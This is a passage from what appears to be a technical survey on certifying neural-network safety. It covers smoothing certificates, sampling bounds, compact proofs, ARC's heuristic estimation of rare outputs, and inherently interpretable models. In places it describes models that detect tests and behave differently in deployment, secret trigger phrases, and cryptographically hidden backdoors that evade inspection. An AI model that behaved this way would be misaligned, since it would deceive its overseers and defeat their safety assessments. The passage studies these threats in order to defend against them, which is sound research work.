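where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.15 and p = 0.75, R is about 0.10. The assessor has to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, but if it is right it has no exceptions within the region.

The region is small. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. A change of size 1.0 can shift 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255 each, so a change of size 0.10 can shift the same 1,000 pixels by less than one level each.

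Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply the method to attribution maps, which score each pixel's importance to a classification. In each of 100 noisy copies of an image, they mark a chosen percentage of the pixels, those with the highest scores, as important. They certify a pixel if they can conclude with high confidence that it would get the same mark on more than 75% of noisy copies. They tested 12 attribution methods on five classifiers and 100 images. One classifier, ResNet-152, has about 60 million weights, roughly 220 times as many as the traffic-sign network in the solver experiments.

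A certified pixel's mark is stable but may be wrong. Anani and colleagues applied two gradient-based methods to the last layer of one classifier. The methods certified nearly all the pixels but located the relevant object no better than chance. The certificate also applies to the smoothed map. It does not establish that the highlighted pixels determine the model's output, so it supports none of the five kinds of safety claim by itself.

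Jin and colleagues test a property closer to sufficiency. They divide an image into 196 patches, show the model only the 49 that an attribution method ranks highest, and check whether the classification stays the same when they reveal up to r more. In one example, revealing three more patches changed the classification from "loggerhead sea turtle" to "coral reef".

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) presents an earlier method that can guarantee the classification stays the same under every such addition, but only for a smoothed model, which averages its predictions over copies of the image in which each patch remains visible with probability λ. The guarantee covers at most 1/(2λ) extra patches, or two when λ is 0.25, and that much smoothing reduces accuracy. Jin and colleagues instead test 150 random additions on the original model, which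 is enough to estimate how often the classification stays the same to within 10 percentage points at 90% confidence. Their method still gives useful results for much larger additions.

They also describe a sample with no failures as certifying "hard stability", meaning that no addition changes the classification. Their theorem establishes only that failures are rare. After 150 draws without a failure, up to 1.5% of additions could still change the classification, at the same 90% confidence.

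The draws also fall mostly on the largest additions. When r is 3, about 98% of the possible additions reveal exactly three patches, and only 0.03% reveal one. Even if every single-patch addition changed the classification, 150 draws would probably miss the problem. Jin and colleagues mention the more cautious alternative of testing each size of addition separately and reporting the lowest survival rate.

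### Relying on the guarantee

A limit on the failure rate applies only to the source of inputs that the assessor sampled. If no request is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the limit. With c = 10, a limit of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 100. But no value of c is large enough for requests that could not have appeared in the test, so the assessor has to keep sampling after release. A strategic model that detects tests creates the same problem, because its behaviour on test requests is not a sample of its behaviour in use. Replaying real requests helps only if the model cannot distinguish a replay from the original.

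Redrawing some features while holding others fixed can also produce inputs that would never occur. For images, Anchors covers everything outside the rule with part of another picture, which Ribeiro and colleagues call "quite unrealistic". They leave the design of realistic draws as an open problem. There are two partial repairs:

- The assessor can use only real records that share the fixed features. This works for short explanations, but if one record in ten has each feature, independently of the others, only one in a million has all six features of a longer explanation.
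- The assessor can have a generative model write the rest of the input. The guarantee then applies to the inputs that this model tends to write.

Using the same samples to choose an explanation and to test it makes the result look better than it is. Suppose an assessor tries 200 explanations that each fail once in 1,000 draws. Each has a 5% chance of passing a 2,996-draw test, so about ten will pass. The assessor can restore the full guarantee by testing the chosen explanation once on fresh samples, or by using ln(m/δ)/ε draws when choosing among m candidates, which is about 8,300 draws for 200 candidates. Developers who keep retraining a model until it passes are also choosing among candidates, so they have to count every attempt in m.

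Showing that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently rare takes a very large number of samples. An agent that handles 50,000 requests a day receives about 18 million a year. To keep the chance of any leak in a year below 1%, the leak rate has to be below about 1 in 1.8 billion. Establishing that at 95% confidence takes 5.5 billion requests without a leak, or 300 years of the agent's traffic. An assessor who knows which requests are most dangerous can sample them more often and correct for this in the calculation, but that doesn't help with failures nobody has anticipated. Some newer methods, covered in the next section, try to estimate the probability of a rare output without having to observe one.

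There is no general way to make sampling work against an adversary who chooses the input, as in the earlier case of a strange phrase that no employee types. If the phrase has ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, ten random tokens match it with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are "statistical rather than robustly adversarial". Smoothing protects against an attacker who can make only small changes to the input, but an attacker who can write the whole request can make larger ones. Smoothing also requires the developer to deploy the smoothed model, which means running many noisy copies of each input.

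## Building a proof from an explanation

A third approach, besides exact solvers and sampling, uses an explanation of the network to shorten a proof about all its inputs. If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists believe, some true claims about all inputs have no short proof. A claim about a particular trained network may still have one, and knowing how the network works could help a researcher find it.

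### Proving how often a network is right

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), on a task called Max-of-K, where a model has to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K was 4 and the numbers ranged from 0 to 63. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, no perceptron layers and a different random seed. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

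The models all work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and copies what it attends to into the output. If the largest number is 50, a 45 gets about 1/480 as much attention as the 50, so the model outputs 50.

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program calculates an accuracy figure from a model's weights. The argument establishes that, for any model of this type, the figure never exceeds the true accuracy. Running the program makes up most of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

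The simplest program runs the model on every sequence. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64.

A shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head takes a weighted average. In the sequence 20, 50, 7, 30, the largest number is 50, and the model produces its answer at the last position, which holds 30. If the model is right whenever 20 is the only other number present, and also whenever 7 is, then a mixture of 20 and 7 cannot make it wrong. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers, which leaves fewer than a million cases.

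The shortest proofs also use the fact that larger numbers get more attention. Numbers far below the largest get so little that the program can assume the same worst case for all of them.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
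| The same, without an averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the path that bypasses the head | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The averaging trick applies when a program needs the worst value of a sum but checking every combination would take too long. Suppose one term is −10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 0. The other is close to +10 when y = 1 and close to 0 when y = 0, give or take 0.1. The sum never falls below −0.1. But if the program takes the worst value of each term separately, it gets −10.1, because it uses y = 1 for the first term and y = 0 for the second. The trick moves the second term's average for each y into the first term. The two large numbers then cancel, and the program gets −0.1.

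Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of which were variations on the shortest kind. They also tested the technique on another 604 models with different values of K.

A proof of 95.3% accuracy allows up to 787,000 wrong sequences, although the models failed on about 13,000. It is a distribution claim about uniformly random sequences, with no sampling error. It would be a universal claim only at 100%, because a disastrous sequence could be among the remaining 4.7%. If the goal is only to establish high accuracy, sampling is simpler and needs just a few hundred runs.

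### Using proofs to grade explanations

A compact proof can also test the explanation it is built from. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes using such proofs to grade any account of a model's mechanism, because a good account should give a high bound from a short calculation. In the Max-of-K models, some of the shortest proofs assume that attention depends on a single pattern, the size of the number. The more closely a model fit that assumption, the higher its bound tended to be for a proof of the same length.

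The bound also depends on the prover's skill. The averaging trick raised it from 34.9% to 70.2%, although Gross and colleagues' measure of how much of the model was unexplained stayed about the same. A low bound could therefore mean a poor explanation or a clumsy proof.

Unlike most language models, the Max-of-K models have no perceptron layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip et al., 2024) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Earlier researchers had explained the rest of such a network but left its perceptron layer as a black box. Others had run every possible input through the layer and recorded the results, but that record is as long as the function it describes. This also becomes impractical for large numbers, since a clock with a million hours has a trillion pairs of inputs. Yip and colleagues instead explain the layer as performing numerical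 integration, which approximates an area by adding up slices.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied a wider family of tasks, in which a network combines two elements of a mathematical group. For example, it might compute the result of rearranging objects twice in succession. They identified what they call a ρ-set circuit and ran compact proofs based on their explanation. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, which gives only 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, so a computer can check every pair directly. On tasks this small, the proofs are useful mainly as tests of the explanations.

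### Leftover noise

Every explanation leaves out part of the model. To get a guaranteed bound, a proof has to assume that the missing part behaves in the worst possible way.

In the Max-of-K models, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices together. The product is almost entirely one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the product with that pattern introduces very little error. An even shorter proof would simplify each matrix first and skip the full multiplication. Each simplification causes a small error, but the worst-case combined error is orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which makes the resulting accuracy bound useless.

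For example, suppose 1,000 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.01. If the signs are random, the total is usually around 0.3, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 10. Depth makes the problem worse, as it does for a verifier's bounds. If each layer could multiply an error by up to 10, a proof about ten layers would have to allow for a factor of 10 billion, even if real errors stayed the same size.

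Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If they're right, better interpretability wouldn't remove the problem.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose borrowing a remedy from physics. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. Renormalisation, a set of methods for describing when such detail can be ignored, repeatedly averages out the finest detail and works out which quantities still matter at the coarser scale. Greenspan and colleagues want similar tools for neural networks, to provide guaranteed limits on the influence of whatever an explanation discards, "or at least diagnostics" for when discarding it is safe.

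This research agenda does not yet offer such a guarantee for a trained language model. In physics, distance or energy provides a natural scale, but Greenspan and colleagues say that researchers still have to discover the right scale for a network. They don't claim that networks meet the strict conditions of the physical theory. The definition of "irrelevant" detail would also matter to a certifier, because detail that hardly affects the average output could still include the response to a rare trigger.

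### Presuming independence

Another response to leftover noise is to stop assuming the worst. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. They call a program that makes estimates this way a heuristic estimator. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to predict networks' behaviour from their weights.

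For example, take three random bits x₁, x₂ and x₃, and let

a = x₁ AND x₂, b = x₁ AND x₃, output = a AND b.

Each of a and b is 1 with probability 1/4. If we presume they are independent, the output is 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But a and b both use x₁, so we can revise this estimate. When x₁ is 0, the output is 0. When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 only if x₂ and x₃ are both 1, which has probability 1/4. The revised estimate is therefore 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, twice the first, and we can calculate it without running the circuit on any input.

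The same reasoning could help estimate the probability of events too rare to sample. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about 3 million in total.

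A missed connection between the conditions can make such an estimate badly wrong. If two of the conditions always occur together, the probability rises to 10⁻¹². If all three do, it rises to one in a million, and the password agent would leak about 18 times a year in its 18 million requests.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu leave open whether any estimator can accept all the good arguments of this kind without accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates for some group of circuits were usually too low, it should already have raised them.

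ARC also wants its estimators to be "mechanistic", a term it has not fully defined. Roughly, such an estimator does not rely on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs, but the only available structural argument suggests an average of 0. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred outputs but keep its estimate of 0 for all other inputs until a further argument justified changing it. The difference matters for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because sampling would overestimate how well it behaves elsewhere.

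### Estimating rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate these probabilities in small language models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, samples them more often and corrects for the oversampling. The other approach fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and uses it to calculate how often the output would occur, even if no known input produces it.

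Importance sampling did better than the activity-based methods. Averaged over eight kinds of text, its best error scores were 2.2 on one model and 3.2 on another. The best scores for the activity-based methods were 3.8 and 4.9, and a constant guess scored 6.5 and 6.9.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies weaknesses in both methods. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no input that triggers them, so its estimate falls to zero, which is the most dangerous error for a certifier. The activity-based approach rescales activations so that they are uncorrelated and then treats them as independent, but uncorrelated activations could still tend to take extreme values on the same inputs. In practice, this assumption mainly causes overestimates.

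The same paper splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one input in ten reaches the first level of some danger score, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, then the probability of reaching the sixth level is one in a million, but each step requires sampling only a one-in-ten event. The method should work best when the score rises gradually towards the failure. If the failure is triggered by a secret phrase that works only when complete, there may be no intermediate levels.

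ARC has since turned to a simpler problem, networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a perceptron's average output as follows:

1. Start with the known distribution of the inputs, a Gaussian (bell curve) for each.
2. Calculate how the first layer's weights change the averages, the correlations and higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure departures from a Gaussian.
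3. Approximate the effect of the activation function on those statistics.
4. Repeat for each layer, then read off the average at the output.

For networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. The advantage was greater for rare events. In one test, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples and estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error under 30%. Drawing 5,695 samples would produce such an event in only about one of every 100 runs.

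With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, so wider networks should allow more layers. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd set up a public contest to improve the method. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, which reduced the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64.

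### From random networks to trained ones

Training can make particular high-order statistics important, and the method for random networks would leave those out. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its current result to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training to record what that step added.

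Watching a model train could also help with deliberately hidden behaviour. As discussed earlier, someone can use cryptography to hide a behaviour in a model's weights so that no efficient inspection can find it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that a program could avoid this obstacle by recording the model's structure as it forms. ARC thinks this might take about as much computation as the training itself, which would double the total.

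The explanation might be as large as the network and equally unreadable. Only the estimator has to be able to use it, so ARC's plan does not depend on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that humans can understand networks. But the plan is at an early stage. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand how to identify structure and feed it to an estimator in even one non-trivial case.

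### Whether every coincidence has a reason

ARC's programme assumes that a suitable explanation exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the informal principle behind this assumption, that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

Eric Neyman turned the principle into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The conjecture concerns reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. In a reversible circuit, different inputs always give different outputs. The "coincidence" is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

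When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, about 1,024 of these inputs would have outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none would is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with this property almost certainly has some structure that explains it.

The conjecture is that there is a fast program, the verifier, which reads a circuit and a piece of advice and meets two conditions:

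- For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

Deciding whether a circuit has the property is coNP-hard. Given any formula F with n variables, we can build a circuit that splits its input into three blocks, x, y and z, of n bits each. The circuit leaves z alone if F(x) is true and flips every bit of z if F(x) is false. An input that ends in n zeros then gives an output that ends in n zeros exactly when F(x) is true, so the circuit has the property exactly when F can never be true. (Neyman's footnote has this reversed, apparently by mistake.) If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Neyman's version is much weaker because the verifier may accept some of them.

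"No request makes the agent leak a password" is also a claim that something never happens across a vast number of inputs. If a similar conjecture held for trained networks, every such claim that was true and too surprising to be chance would have a short argument that a program could check quickly. A developer could in principle give that argument to the certifier, but the conjecture doesn't provide a way to find it.

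The verifier's acceptance would also be much weaker than a proof. Neyman describes circuits that leave their first n bits unchanged and scramble the rest with no visible pattern. About 37% of these circuits have the property by chance. The verifier must accept these, but nothing visible distinguishes them from the 63% that have a bad input, so it could accept all of them.

The conjecture remains open. Neyman reports that in experiments with one way of generating small circuits, the circuits with the property had very obvious structure. This supports the conjecture only mildly, because structure can be better hidden in larger circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself.

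In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) state a version of the conjecture for neural networks and take no position on whether it is true. They first needed random networks that behave like random functions. Under a standard approximation, very wide networks behave this way exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. ReLU would need an adjustment because it never outputs a negative number, so its average is above zero. The networks may also have to be exponentially wide.

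Neyman says a refutation might cause ARC to lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and to change direction. A refutation would not affect compact proofs about particular networks, since those don't require every network to have an explanation.

### Relying on an estimate without a proof

The bound from a compact proof may be too low to be useful, but it is never too high. A heuristic estimate can be too optimistic without any sign of error.

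Suppose an estimator puts the agent's leak rate at 10⁻¹⁸, but there is a 1% chance that it missed a connection and the true rate is one in a million. Then there is a 1% chance of about 18 leaks a year. Reducing the estimate to 10⁻³⁰ would not change that, because almost all the risk comes from the possible missed connection.

ARC answers that an estimator doesn't have to verify each explanation if the whole procedure is accurate on average over the randomness of training. That would be enough for a developer who runs the procedure honestly. An outside certifier would need evidence that the developer had followed it, and a procedure that is accurate on average over many training runs could still make a large error on the one model under assessment.

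Researchers could measure how often an estimator misses a connection by training many small networks with rare failures of known probability, running the estimator on each and counting the serious underestimates. The result would apply only to the kinds of failure they had thought to plant.

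## Training the model to be explainable

Exact solvers, sampling and compact proofs all start from a trained network. A developer could instead train a network to be easy to explain. This is consistent with the hardness theorems, which concern methods that must work on every network. In the Max-of-K models, for example, training could strengthen the single attention pattern that some of the shortest proofs rely on. However, a network trained to be easy to explain may perform worse at its task.

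### Networks that output their own reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, train a classifier with two outputs. One is the usual prediction. The other is a score between 0 and 1 for each input feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 make up a proposed sufficient reason, S. Each training step runs the network twice:

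1. The network receives the input and outputs a prediction and a set S.
2. The training program keeps the features in S and replaces all the others.
3. The network receives the altered input, and the program penalises any change in the prediction.

Training minimises

L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card

where L_pred penalises wrong predictions, L_faith penalises a changed prediction in step 3, and L_card is the sum of the feature scores. Without L_card, the network could avoid the second penalty by always proposing the whole input.

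The kind of sufficiency the network learns depends on how the program replaces the other features. Setting them to a fixed value, such as black pixels, tests only one completion. Drawing them at random trains the network to give probable reasons. For a region claim, the program changes the other features in small steps, within a permitted distance, to look for values that alter the prediction, and trains the network on the worst values it finds.

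The table compares networks trained with such attacks to two methods that explain ordinary classifiers, Anchors and SIS (a search for sufficient input subsets). "Size" is the average share of the input that an explanation includes, and "held" is the share of explanations that remained sufficient under attack. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Anchors: size | Anchors: held | SIS: size | SIS: held | Self-explaining: size | Self-explaining: held | Change in accuracy |
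|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.0% | 97.5% | 2.4% | 98.1% | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 86.5% | 0.9% | 84.6% | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet | 20.3% | 88.9% | 0.15% | 77.3% | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7% |

On ImageNet, the self-explaining network took about a ten-thousandth of a second per explanation, compared with two minutes for Anchors and more than four minutes for SIS. Training takes at least twice as much computation as usual, and more if it includes attacks.

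Training with attacks also makes a network less sensitive to small changes, which a certifier would welcome. Part of the improvement may come from this lower sensitivity rather than from a better choice of pixels.

None of these explanations comes with a proof, because an attack can miss a bad completion. On ImageNet, the attacks broke about one explanation in five. A certifier would still have to send each proposed set to a verifier, although that takes one check per explanation instead of one per feature.

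The results on text are harder to interpret. On two language tasks, about 95% of the explanations held with random replacement, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. But the explanations contained 50% and 54% of the input. When Bassan and colleagues nearly removed the size penalty on MNIST, explanations also settled at 50% of the input, probably because the untrained scores fell on either side of 0.5 at random. The language networks may therefore have learned little about which words matter.

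### Models that add up separate features

Another option is to restrict the architecture. A neural additive model gives each input feature its own small network and adds up the outputs:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The model answers "yes" if the score is at least 0. No feature affects another's contribution, so an assessor can examine each one separately.

Suppose a loan applicant has a score of 5, and permitted changes to the application could lower it by at most 4.5 through income, 2 through debt, 1.5 through savings and 1 through the age of the account. If we hold income fixed, the other three can lower the score by at most 4.5 in total, so the score stays positive and income alone is a sufficient reason for the approval. If a search frees features one at a time and starts with income, the score can fall by only 0.5 more, so the search has to keep the other three features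 fixed and gives a reason with three features instead of one.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake by ranking the features first. For each feature, a verifier narrows down the largest drop that a permitted change can cause, until the algorithm can rank them all. The algorithm then holds the features with the largest drops and uses a binary search to find how many it needs. Replacing a held feature with one that has a larger drop never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so no set smaller than the one it finds can be sufficient. With 1,000 features, the final search takes about 10 checks of the whole model, compared with 1,000 for the one-at-a-time search.

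People usually interpret an additive model by plotting each component at sampled values, which can miss a narrow dip. In one example from a credit dataset, a user might conclude from the plots that a single feature determines a favourable decision, although small changes to two other features can reverse it. The verifier's bounds rule out this kind of error.

An additive structure is not always enough to make explanation easy, however. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, classify the difficulty of checking a sufficient reason and of finding a smallest one:

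| Values a feature can take | Components are smooth curves | Components are neural networks or tree ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| A short list | P | P |
| Any whole number in a large range | P | coNP-hard |
| Any real number in a range | P | coNP-hard |

With 50 features that take ten values each, a program can find every feature's largest drop by running the components 500 times, although there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs. When a feature can take any real value, the program has to find the lowest point of a one-input neural network, and the single-input constructions described earlier show that this can be hard. The fast algorithm is consistent with this result because its speed is measured in calls to a verifier, each of which can take exponential time in the worst case. The calls are manageable when the component networks are small.

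Difficulty also depends on the question. Even when every feature has a short list of values, deciding whether a feature ever affects the answer is coNP-complete, and counting the ways to fill in the remaining features that preserve an answer is #P-complete. Rounding the scores can make the counting easy. If 100 features have ten values each and all scores are whole numbers between 0 and 10,000, a program can add one feature at a time and record how many combinations of values reach each total. That takes about 10 million steps instead of 10¹⁰⁰.

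Additive models cannot represent many ordinary combinations of features. For example, an additive model might classify reviews using two features, whether the adjective is "good" or "bad" and whether "not" comes before it. "Good" and "not bad" should each score at least 0, while "bad" and "not good" should each score below 0. But the two pairs must have the same total score because each uses the same four contributions, so the model cannot score all four phrases correctly. Additive models may suit a credit application with a few dozen entries, but they cannot replace a language model.

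### Structure imposed by training

In the late 2010s, researchers who verify neural networks began trying a less drastic approach. They kept the usual architecture but trained the weights to make verification easier. One method, training for ReLU stability, penalizes neurons whose inputs can be either positive or negative within the region, because only those neurons require a verifier to consider two cases. Reducing their number from 24 to 10 cuts the possible combinations of cases from about 17 million to 1,024.

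Certified training calculates bounds on the network's outputs during training and penalises the worst output that the bounds allow, even if no real input produces it. This favours weights for which simple bounds are tight. For example, simple bounds could not prove that the earlier network for "x₁ OR NOT x₁" always outputs 1, but they immediately prove it for a network that computes the same function by ignoring x₁ and outputting 1. Ladner and Althoff used a similar idea to retrain their autoencoder. Certified networks have usually been less accurate than ordinary ones. Their region claims are easier to prove, but their internals are no easier to read.

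In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code in a way meant to make them easier to interpret. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations.

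They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, holding everything outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, or "dense", model that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

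Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A long list dilutes the average, so the researchers predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unknown failure is much stronger evidence for an explanation than reproducing the outputs that researchers used to find it.

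Sparsity does not remove the worst-case hardness. The guest-list network used to prove that circuit search is NP-complete is sparse, because each pair neuron connects to only two guests. With 3,000 guests, about one in 1,000 of its possible weights is nonzero, the same share as in the sparsest transformers. The evidence that sparse models are easier to explain is therefore experimental. Even in these models, the search isn't guaranteed to find a smallest circuit, and Gao and colleagues sometimes removed leftover nodes by hand.

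Much of a sparse model also remains unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, asked a language model to describe the contexts in which the removal mattered, and tested the description on new text. By their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had a reliable description. The figure was 9.6% for another sparse model, 1.5% for its dense counterpart and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model.

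### The price in capability

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of similar ability. At that rate, the sparse equivalent of a $100 million training run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Better software could reduce the gap but probably not close it, because the fastest circuits in modern AI chips multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues conclude that it will be infeasible to train interpretable frontier models this way.

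Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves its ability and readability. But keeping the circuits readable has proved hard beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues reported the same limit in November 2026.

Other kinds of structure impose a smaller penalty. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) leaves the weights dense but allows only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each perceptron layer to be active at a time. A language model given a description of one of these neurons was right 86.6% of the time about whether a passage activated it, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would score 50%. The sparse model's perceptron layers had to be eight times as wide to match the dense model's loss. The sparse model has only five layers and writes children's stories, so the results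 may not carry over to large models.

Developers can also add structure after training. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained a model with 7 billion weights until it used only 0.44% of its attention connections between tokens. Its loss rose slightly, from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across their experiments, circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections. The method simplifies how information moves between tokens but leaves the perceptron layers dense.

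Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, probably the largest model designed to be interpretable from the start, and describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). A layer just before its output uses a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts. As in an additive model, each concept adds a known amount to the score of each possible token. Its developers report average benchmark results within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. They also report that the performance lost to interpretability stayed roughly constant as they increased computation a thousandfold. If independent tests confirm this, the loss need not rule out building a frontier model this way.

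Steerling's design makes only the last step easy to explain. An ordinary transformer still computes the concepts from the prompt, so deciding whether any prompt could suppress the concept of a password is as hard as before. Some information also bypasses the labelled concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes unlabelled side channels as a way to recover the performance that a strict concept layer loses. Dangerous behaviour could depend on information in such a channel without showing up in the labels.

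### A readable stand-in

If a readable model is too expensive to deploy, a developer might train one to imitate the deployed model. Gao and colleagues tried this by connecting a sparse model to a dense one through "bridges", which translate activations between the two at every stage. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task.

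An imperfect stand-in can help researchers find problems, because they can test each suspected failure on the deployed model. But like the simplified models described earlier, a stand-in may lack a fault that the deployed model has. To certify that a problem is absent, the assessor must therefore also show that the two models agree on every relevant input.

Two networks can also produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a type of replacement network that researchers often use to trace circuits. In a toy model with a known mechanism, the replacement could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts, matching the model's behaviour but misrepresenting how the model worked.

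Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would take less compute and could support a safety case, but the assessor would still need evidence about inputs outside that set.

### When the explanation becomes the target

Researchers who select circuits for being small and accurate may get circuits that the model does not use. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then tests whether those circuits describe the original model.

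In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the gender of the first of two people. Every example used to find the circuit paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must have relied mainly on the first rule. The search often returned a circuit that followed the second rule and was almost always wrong on these prompts. Another search looked for a circuit that performed a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found one of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to contain such a mechanism.

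The author attributes this to the search method rather than to sparse training. The search set the nodes outside each circuit to zero, and the author thinks that replacing them with their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given larger but more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by a stricter test, which replaces the activations outside the circuit with values drawn from ordinary text. A commenter on the post suggests removing random or adversarially chosen groups of nodes, because removing everything outside the circuit lets the search pick nodes whose effects happen to cancel.

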